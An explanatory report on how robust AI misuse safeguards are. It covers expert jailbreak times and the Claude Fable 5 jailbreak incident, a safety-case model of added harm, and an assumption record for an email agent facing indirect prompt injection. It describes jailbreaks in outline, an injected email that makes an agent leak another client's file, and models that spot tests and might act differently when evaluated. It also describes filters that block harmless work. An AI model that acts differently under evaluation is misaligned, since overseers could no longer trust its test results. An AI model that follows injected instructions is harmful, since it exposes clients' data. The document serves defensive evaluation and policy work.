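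There is little direct evidence on how the cost of defeating safeguards has changed. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the security company Irregular reports that the average cost per success in its long hacking scenarios was 2.7 times lower than with GPT-5.4. Those scenarios involve breaking into ordinary computer systems, not getting past an AI model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues see some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building them. Their main example is that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to plant unwanted behaviour, but this doesn't show that such an attack used to take more resources.

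### AI systems that attack

AI systems are getting better at hacking very quickly. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks they could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. But a model that is good at breaking into company networks isn't necessarily good at jailbreaking other models.

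The tests by Kurakin and colleagues are more relevant because the success rate against one unchanged target nearly tripled when a much stronger model attacked it. The 2025 study of twelve defences also found that automated attackers could break systems that had passed their original tests.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated search that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But Anthropic reports that the firm Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying the search to safeguards very similar to Fable 5's and did not find a universal jailbreak.

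### The UK AI Security Institute's test record

The Institute has published how long its experts took to defeat the safeguards of several systems. The first two rows of the table cover unnamed systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The other rows come from the developers' system cards.

| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known attack |
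| Later unnamed system | Biological | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak that worked on every harmful request supplied, including in longer tasks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a longer task, but no reliable completion of whole tasks |
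| GPT-5.6, by July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some of which allowed long tasks |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is about fortyfold, and it came from better defences. In his talk on the results, Davies said he would have been very happy to hear of such a change six months earlier. Some of the difference may be due to the public attack, since the experts might have taken much longer on the first system if they had needed to invent an attack themselves.

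The two systems are also a poor guide to safeguards in general. Other figures from Davies vary almost as much at a single point in time. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then.

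The 2026 rows can't be read as a continuation of the same trend, because they concern a different kind of misuse and the testers had different access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the testers see the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and each filter's decision as it happened. Ordinary attackers have none of these. In earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI had switched off some protections so that the Institute could examine the others separately. The Institute warned that its times for Fable 5 don't measure the model's robustness relative to others, because the testing period was short and its methods needed a lot of adapting.

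The record also can't show how fast attackers improve. The Institute found that experts needed ten minutes to defeat the first of the two unnamed systems and, six months later, seven hours to defeat the second. But it has no six-month figure for the first system. If experts could have defeated that system in five minutes by then, the second was 84 times as hard for them, not 42. Measuring their improvement would require keeping an old system unchanged and attacking it again.

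There is less information about newer models. As eWeek reported, the Institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Institute's list of its work up to late October 2026 includes studies of Kimi K3's hacking ability and of GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. The list has no new figure for how long experts need to defeat a hosted model's safeguards.

### What defenders have gained

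Testers can measure defenders' progress by keeping the attacker the same and changing the system it attacks. Anthropic did this with an automated attacker based on a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse requests. The attacker could send up to 400 messages and go back whenever the target blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of hacking tasks with the ordinary Opus 4.7 as its target, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. These results are good evidence of progress against that attacker, but they may exaggerate progress against others, because Anthropic trained Fable 5's filters partly on attacks from its own automated systems.

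Outsiders also found Fable 5's safeguards difficult to bypass. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours using established techniques to try to get help with ransomware, and failed. Trajectory Labs had a working attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. AI4I's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, using the same kinds of automated attack and the same five judges for each model. All three resisted most of the attacks.

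OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost roughly $1 million at a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks. That fell to 10.0% with the initial safeguards on, and to 0% after OpenAI added more. But experts at the UK AI Security Institute, who had unusual access, found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the Institute expects more testing to find similar ones. For GPT-5.5, a configuration problem had prevented the Institute from checking whether OpenAI's final fixes worked.

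Defences against prompt injection have improved too. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attackers given ten tries fell slightly, but was still about 50% against models released up to July 2025. The success rates in the 2026 results described earlier are much lower, such as 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with up to 15 tries, although the attacks were different.

More capable models don't automatically resist attack better. In a public contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in filters and training, and says attackers have responded to each advance with more sophisticated methods.

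Part of the improvement comes from safeguards that also block legitimate users. Fable 5's filters are set to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless work. A developer could make a system almost impossible to jailbreak by blocking nearly everything, so a falling attack success rate is more informative when reported with the false-alarm rate.

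Safeguards can be useful even if they eventually fail. The UK AI Security Institute argues that they give defenders time to prepare, much as the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview did.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, Anthropic made several claims about its safeguards against hacking. ITPro quotes the company's announcement that a contest "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Quartz (2026) reports the broader claim that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours testing without finding one.

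Anthropic was more cautious in the system card, where it wrote that it didn't expect the filters to be perfectly robust, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It also disclosed there that the Institute had partial success within hours. Public contestants spent most of the 1,000 hours attacking a different system, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A private contest on Fable 5 itself had received only 2,000 submissions. If these took as long as the public ones, they added up to about 20 hours of work.

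Anthropic also concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, the already public model that usually answers flagged requests instead. The filters had triggered consistently in Anthropic's tests, including one of attacks on the software inside Chrome, where they flagged 407 of 410 runs after an average of 27 steps.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, three days after the release, used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both Fable 5 and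 Mythos 5 for everyone. CNAS, a Washington think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. CNAS reports that the government called its source a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same demonstration code. This is fairly strong evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it comes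 from the company whose product was at stake.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The block rate is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop attacks it wasn't trained to recognise.

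According to Anthropic, the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was still true when Fable 5 returned. The Amazon researchers' attack was narrow, and Anthropic had said in advance that narrow jailbreaks would exist. One failed assumption was that the filters would catch users' requests as reliably as they caught the requests in Anthropic's tests. This failure may have done little harm if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work.

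The more serious mistake was to assume that the government would tolerate a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic and the government disagreed about P, the property that the system had to keep. For Anthropic, P was that nobody could unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but the government acted as though a single worrying bypass counted as a failure. More testing for universal jailbreaks wouldn't have resolved this disagreement. The case also doesn't show that attack methods had advanced in three days, since the main change was that many more people could try to jailbreak the system.

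Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can obtain it. CNAS proposes similar criteria for the government. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak's severity can change over time. For example, a jailbreak might make a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

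## How do assumptions enter an estimate of real-world risk?

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5, there was no agreed way to calculate how much danger a jailbreak adds. A red team can report that it needed seven hours to defeat a safeguard, but that doesn't show whether seven hours is enough to deter someone planning serious harm. To calculate the added danger, a developer has to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much the assistant helps them.

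*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could argue that its hosted assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a threshold T of expected harm each year. Without safeguards, the assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Expected harm is harm weighted by its probability, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10 deaths. The paper doesn't set T. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a way to set it, also in terms of expected harm, and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds.

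### Measuring the cost of evasion

The developer first asks experts on the threat to write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover each stage of the route to harm, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. The experts keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tailor their work to it. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the experts substitute safer ones and must justify the substitution. The method follows the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards.

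A red team then tries to get useful answers. Its members may take the requests in any order, reword them, search the internet and buy jailbreaks that other people have found. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). Each member's results form a curve of how many requests they have fulfilled over time.

Account bans need separate treatment because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts. The system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't try. If a tester works for 10 hours and triggers three bans, and each new account takes 20 hours, the adjusted time is 70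 hours.

The hypothetical developer patches its filters every 24 hours by retraining them on any jailbreaks it has found. A tester with a working jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next patch, but a real attacker, according to the paper, can use only about three answers a day. To match that pace, the developer also patches after every three fulfilled requests during the test.

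Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours the red team worked. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult and recommend continuous testing, so the developer has to extrapolate less.

### The model of added harm

The next step converts evasion time into harm. The paper assumes that the attackers are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. The developer needs these estimates from experts and from tests of the assistant's abilities:

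- $a$, the number of attempts a year
- $D$, the average damage from a successful attempt
- $f(t)$, which describes how the attempts are spread over different amounts of time $t$
- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{open}}(t)$, the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds without the assistant and with an unguarded version of it

If $p_{\text{safe}}(t)$ is the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, the yearly risks without the assistant and with it are

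$$R_{\text{none}}=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt,\qquad R_{\text{safe}}=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{safe}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Each integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. (The paper prints the unguarded curve in the first equation, apparently by mistake, since its own definitions call for the curve without the assistant.) The harm that the assistant adds, which the paper calls uplift, is the difference:

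$$U=R_{\text{safe}}-R_{\text{none}}.$$

The red team's results determine $p_{\text{safe}}$. Suppose a novice with the unguarded assistant makes $Q$ requests a week, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ weeks. If getting round the safeguards for those $r$ requests takes another $E(r)$ weeks, then

$$p_{\text{safe}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{open}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but $E(r)$ weeks later. This reduces the risk because some people give up before then.

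### An invented case

Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, half lasting 4 weeks and half lasting 12, and the safeguards delay an attacker by 8 weeks. Setting $D$ to 1, to count successes rather than damage, gives these results.

| Situation | Success in 4 weeks | Success in 12 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 5% | 0.60 |
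| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Same assistant after a universal jailbreak | 1% | 5% | 0.60 |

The first figure, the risk without the assistant, is $10\times0.001+10\times0.01=0.11$ successes a year, or about one every nine years. The unguarded assistant raises it to about one every 20 months. With safeguards, somebody who has 12 weeks loses 8 of them and has 4 left for productive work, which gives a 1% chance of success, the same as without the assistant. Somebody who has only 4 weeks never gets past the safeguards and does better to work without the assistant, an option that the paper's last equation leaves out. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds nothing to the risk. A universal jailbreak that takes no time to use brings back the whole increase of 0.49 successes a year.

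The average time attackers need to evade the safeguards isn't enough to calculate the risk. If half the attackers succeeded immediately and the other half needed 16 weeks, the average would still be 8 weeks, but the expected number of successes would be about 0.36. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat $E(r)$ as a probability distribution.

Eight weeks is also far longer than the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed in the tests Davies described, where they took at most seven hours. Seven hours is about 1.5% of a 12-week attempt at 40 hours a week, so the safeguards would barely delay an attacker as quick as the experts. Most novices would be slower, and bans would delay them further, but a novice who obtains an expert's jailbreak doesn't need the expert's skill.

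### The model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make them all conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. The right-hand column lists ways each assumption could instead make the estimate too low.

| Assumption | How the estimate could be too low |
|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | Some harm may take days |
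| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | The assistant may encourage more people to try |
| Attempts are independent | One success may show other people what works |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It may also lead attackers to more damaging targets |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | They may skip requests that the safeguards block and find those answers elsewhere |
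| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | They may collect answers quickly while a jailbreak works |

Assuming a fixed number of attempts can hide a large increase in risk. If the assistant's reputation doubled the attempts in the invented case to 40, expected successes would rise to 0.22 a year, even if the safeguards kept each attempt's chance of success at its old level. The model's estimate of added harm would still be zero, because it uses the same $a$ with and without the assistant. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) avoids this problem by separately estimating the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack and distinguishes AI's effects on success, the volume of attacks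 and the choice of targets. It warns against basing decisions on its figures without further checks, because language models supplied some of the estimates.

The success curves are hard to measure. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. They randomly assigned participants to use either leading AI models or only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly compares $p_{\text{open}}$ with $p_{\text{none}}$. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. With only nine successes, chance could easily explain the difference, and the result is also compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. A later analysis that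 pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. If that were the effect in the invented case, the unguarded assistant would raise expected successes from 0.11 to only 0.15 a year.

Tests on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer who based the success curves on those tests would estimate far more added harm than one who used the laboratory trial. The trial is better evidence about work done by hand, but the models it tested are now well over a year old. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such trials can take months while models advance from week to week. It suggests predicting each new model's effect from cheaper tests and saving human trials for spot checks.

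### Are the attackers novices?

One claim in the safety case is that the assistant could raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. If that is wrong, the calculation may be right for novices but leave out most of the risk. Suppose a well-funded group also makes one attempt a year, and the assistant raises its chance of success from 20% to 40%. That adds 0.20 expected successes a year, more than all 20 novices combined would achieve without AI. An 8-week delay would matter little to a group that had planned for two years.

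There is good reason to consider terrorist groups and states as well as individual attackers. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), cites cases of misuse by all three. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026), notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the attacker before testing, including technical skill, money and time.

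Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives its highest score for added capability to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. A safeguard could fail badly by that scale without changing the estimate from a risk model that counts only novices.

The figure for "no assistant" also depends on which other assistants people can use. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of using an automated random search to find a jailbreak that worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If novices in the invented case already had the unguarded success rates because of a rival assistant, $R_{\text{none}}$ would be 0.60, and a second assistant that was no more helpful would add nothing even without safeguards. A developer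 who compared that second assistant with a world without AI would report an increase of 0.49.

### Is the red team more able than the attackers?

The safety case also depends on red team members being more competent, on average, than novice attackers. Skill made a large difference when Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations put together by experts. Of the random combinations, 6.3% met their standard for a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the experts' combinations. A developer who hired mediocre testers could therefore greatly overestimate the effort needed to evade its safeguards.

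Comparing averages is not enough, because attackers can share what the best of them discover and may be able to pay someone else to do the work. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a subscription chatbot that is openly advertised to criminals and promises unfiltered answers. Researchers traced its main abilities to a commercial model. A subscriber to such a service pays a monthly fee instead of spending weeks working out how to evade a model's safeguards.

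Clymer and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. The developer they describe pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay, and lets the red team search for them as an attacker would. These measures work only for jailbreaks that the developer can find or buy, so the red team's results won't include a jailbreak that a group keeps to itself.

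### Does the assistant behave in tests as it does in use?

The red team's curves apply to the public only if the assistant treats testers and customers alike. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 AI models could tell tests from real use well above chance, but it did not measure whether they act differently as a result.

A model that recognised a test might refuse more often, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The safety case gives two reasons not to expect deliberate deception of this kind: a model is unlikely to have aims that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and models did not seem able to keep up the pretence reliably. The first reason is still somewhat persuasive, but the second relies on a study from 2024, so a developer would need new evidence for a current model.

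### When safeguards suddenly fail

The hypothetical developer tests the assistant before release and keeps testing it afterwards. The developer promises to act within one month if the estimated risk is heading above T, by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether a month is soon enough.

In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Each attempt keeps the chance of success it has already reached, and that chance then grows as fast as it would with an unguarded assistant. The risk rises gradually because most attempts still need weeks of work. In the paper's example, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who responds within one month has two months to spare.

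The simulation adds three assumptions to the earlier six. The first is that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like the unguarded one. The second is that the rate at which a novice's chance of success grows depends only on their current chance and on the assistant. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start.

The three-month margin depends on the example settings. Suppose that, in the invented case, attempts succeed only at the end and the jailbreak helps only those who start after it appears. The added risk stays at zero for 4 weeks, rises to 0.09 successes a year when the first short attempts finish, and reaches 0.49 after 12 weeks. If T is 0.2, the developer has 12 weeks to respond, but if T is 0.05 it has only 4, which leaves no margin. Attempts already under way would probably benefit too, so the real margins would be shorter.

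The three months also start when the jailbreak appears, even if the developer hasn't noticed it. If the developer takes ten weeks to find a jailbreak that a few people have kept private, a one-month response will finish after the three months are over. Restricting access may not help much by then. Someone who collected hundreds of answers in a weekend can keep using them after the developer closes the account, which contradicts the assumption that extra requests don't help. A widely publicised jailbreak may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

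The argument fails altogether if harm takes only days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such threats to future work. Tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox suggest that some cyberattacks may be this fast. The response also depends on the developer controlling the assistant, and a developer that publishes the weights gives up that control.

The suspension of Fable 5 is a real case to compare with the one-month promise. It shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. It is weaker evidence that a developer would choose to, because Anthropic was acting under an order.

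### Criticism from safety engineers

Engineers have written safety cases for decades, including for nuclear plants and aircraft. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished system seems safe to release. They write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because test planes didn't crash. They want a safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of service.

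They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to do. To avoid this, developers should identify each hazard, remove it if they can, reduce the risk if they can't, and record who accepts the risk that remains. For an assistant with dangerous knowledge, that means looking at the training data before relying on refusals and filters. They also found that one published safety case template for cyberattacks lists evidence directly under a claim, without explaining why the evidence supports it.

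They mainly criticize two papers from 2024, one of which Clymer also led, rather than the misuse safety case, but some of the criticism applies to it too. The safety case covers the period after release in detail, with continuous testing and a deadline for repairs. But it starts with an assistant that is already dangerous, and mentions removing harmful training data only in an appendix. Several of its most important claims, including that all nine modelling assumptions are conservative, rest only on "expert assessment". A reader can't check that judgement without knowing what the experts considered and why they reached it.

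Supporters of AI safety cases accept part of this. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute write that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for an advanced AI system. They also describe engineers who develop a safety case alongside the system and consult it when making decisions, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues want.

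*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case for advanced AI with established safety engineering and finds that they agree on several points, such as building the case for a whole application from cases for its components. It also finds a gap in part of the argument, the claim that an AI system couldn't cause harm by scheming (secretly working against its developers) because it lacked certain abilities. Nobody had shown that every route to harm required those abilities. The full case filled this gap by considering the routes separately and adding controls. The misuse safety case could do the same for its claim that only one route matters.

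*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a collection of expert opinions, quotes a different objection from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He worries that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason less well about its risks, and he would rather they gathered evidence of danger. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases for very powerful systems. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so his concern about reasoning applies to bad safety cases rather than to the method.

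In the same collection, Clymer defends safety cases by saying that writing them has helped him think more clearly about how to reduce risk. But he considers risk reports, in which companies disclose the dangers they have observed, a better near-term policy goal. A developer could also use the model of added harm in a risk report, and would then have to publish the estimate even if it exceeded T.

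## What should a record of the assumptions contain?

Several claims in the misuse safety case rest on "expert assessment", and a reader can't check them without knowing what the experts assumed. An assumption record lists each assumption behind a robustness claim, the evidence for it, and what would show it to be false. Someone who had no part in the tests should be able to use the record a year later to decide whether the claim still applies. Three existing guides cover parts of what such a record needs.

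### Existing guidance

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist in 2019 for researchers who publish defences, mostly of image classifiers. They ask researchers to state a precise threat model, test the complete defence with adaptive attacks, and release the same model they tested. They also ask researchers to report all attack settings, the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, and a curve showing how the attack success rate rises with the size of the permitted change.

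One item on the checklist concerns tests that use several attacks. Suppose one attack succeeds on photographs 1 to 30 out of a hundred, and another on photographs 21 to 50. Each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 50 photographs. If $s_i(a)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on case $i$ and 0 when it fails, the figure to report for $n$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a} s_i(a),$$

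which is 50% here. Reporting only the best single attack would give 30%.

The checklist covers a defence at the moment of publication. It has no item for naming a responsible person or planning to test again. But Carlini and colleagues expected their advice to become outdated. They dated the list 18 February 2019, called it a living document, and predicted that the most common mistakes would change.

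The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays much more attention to change over time. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers of advanced AI:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers considered and any assumptions made.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop people from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep them off the system altogether, and some keep the others effective over time.
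3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and have outsiders either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks may appear after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together are enough.

The principles exclude protection against theft of the model, so a developer who follows them may never write down that a claim depends on the weights staying secret. They also concern users who want harmful help, so a company worried about prompt injection, where the user is the victim, has to adapt them. The fourth step calls for regular reassessment, but none of the five steps requires the developer to state what observation would show, between reassessments, that a particular assumption is false.

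The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides a vocabulary for recording these assumptions. Its latest final edition, from March 2025, sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that generate text or pictures, the goals are to put the system out of service, make it misbehave, extract private information, or get round its restrictions on misuse. A firm that goes through the categories may notice attackers it had forgotten, such as a supplier who tampers with a model before delivery. The taxonomy also notes that how a developer releases a model affects what attackers can do. But it has no place for a firm's own tests or their dates, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

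Each type of attack has an index number, such as NISTAML.015 for "indirect prompt injection", so two firms can check that they mean the same thing by a term. A record that uses these numbers should name the edition. Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index begins.

Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. It refers to "SI" (for "super intelligence") systems where the 2025 edition had "AI". In a June announcement, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. This is also an argument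 for revising the records of assumptions about those systems.

### A record for an email agent

Suppose a firm of solicitors uses an agent that reads incoming email, searches client files and answers simple questions by itself. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions to include part of another client's file in the reply. The table gives each field of an assumption record, its source, and what the firm might enter. "Added here" marks fields that none of the three guides includes.

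| Field | Where it comes from | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Carlini and colleagues; AISI | Agent 3.2, on the hosted model version of 14 September 2026; filter on its strictest setting; can read all client files; can reply only to the sender; no memory between emails |
| Protected property | AISI | The agent reveals text from another client's file in at most 5% of attacked cases |
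| Attacker's goals | Carlini and colleagues; Vassilev and colleagues | To obtain any such text by indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015, March 2025 edition) |
| Permissions | Carlini and colleagues; Vassilev and colleagues | Can send emails and attachments and see the replies; knows how the agent and filter work; has neither the weights nor the filter's scores |
| Resources | Partly AISI, which asks who the attackers are | Up to 20 emails per case; two weeks; $5,000 of computing |
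| Exclusions | Added here | Dishonest staff; stolen passwords; stolen weights; harm other than disclosure, such as deleted emails |
| Tests and their effort | Carlini and colleagues; AISI | 150 cases, each attacked by an adaptive automated search and by two people, who spent 40 hours each; 2 successes (1.3%) within 20 emails and 18 (12%) within 200 |
| Evidence for each assumption | Partly Carlini and colleagues and AISI | In the next table |
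| Observation that would show it false | Added here | In the next table |
| Responsible person | Added here | The head of IT |
| Date | Partly AISI, which asks for regular reassessment | Tested 2–13 November 2026; approved 16 November |

The record needs a separate field for the attacker's resources because the guides differ on how to treat them. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as much time as necessary. That is good advice for testing whether a defence works at all, but the agent in this example fails gradually as the attacker puts in more effort, and its owner needs to know how quickly.

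The record should list the threats the firm has excluded. If it didn't mention stolen passwords, for example, a reader couldn't tell whether the firm had decided to leave them out or had never thought of them.

Carlini and colleagues require the claim as a whole to be falsifiable. Each assumption in the record should be falsifiable too, because an assumption can fail long before anyone notices a successful attack.

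| Assumption | Evidence | Observation that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets at most 20 tries | Weak: the mail server accepts 20 emails a day from each address, but an attacker can open more addresses | Logs show more than 20 similar emails from one or more addresses |
| Outsiders can't see the filter's scores | Staff searched the headers of 500 outgoing emails and found none | A score turns up in anything that an outsider can read |
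| The agent can reply only to the sender | The mail server enforces the rule; testers tried 300 other addresses and the server blocked them all | The agent sends an email to anybody else, or an update adds forwarding |
| The hosted model is the one tested | The developer promises 30 days' notice of changes; the firm repeats 100 fixed questions every week | A new version name, or a clear shift in the weekly answers |
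| The agent treats test emails like real ones | Testers adapted real emails; nobody measured the effect | The same attack succeeds more often in a live mailbox than in the test one |

The first row of the record is the most important. An attacker with ten addresses could send 200 emails in a day, and the success rate in tests at that level of effort was 12%, far above the promised 5%. The firm knew this when it approved the claim. It might have had a good reason, perhaps that it expected few attackers to bother, but the weakness is written down, so the head of IT can't later say that nobody saw it.

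Almost no evidence supports the last row. Leaving it out would make the record look stronger without making the agent any safer. A later tester who reads "nobody measured the effect" at least knows where to start.

### A vague claim and a precise one

The firm could tell its clients that its email agent is "resistant to prompt injection". The sentence would be true in some sense if the agent had resisted a single clumsy attempt, and no test result could clearly contradict it. With the record, the firm can say something more useful:

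*Version 3.2 of the agent, with the settings in the record, reveals text from another client's file in at most 5% of cases to an outsider who can send up to 20 emails and see the replies, and who knows how the agent works but has neither the weights nor the filter's scores.*

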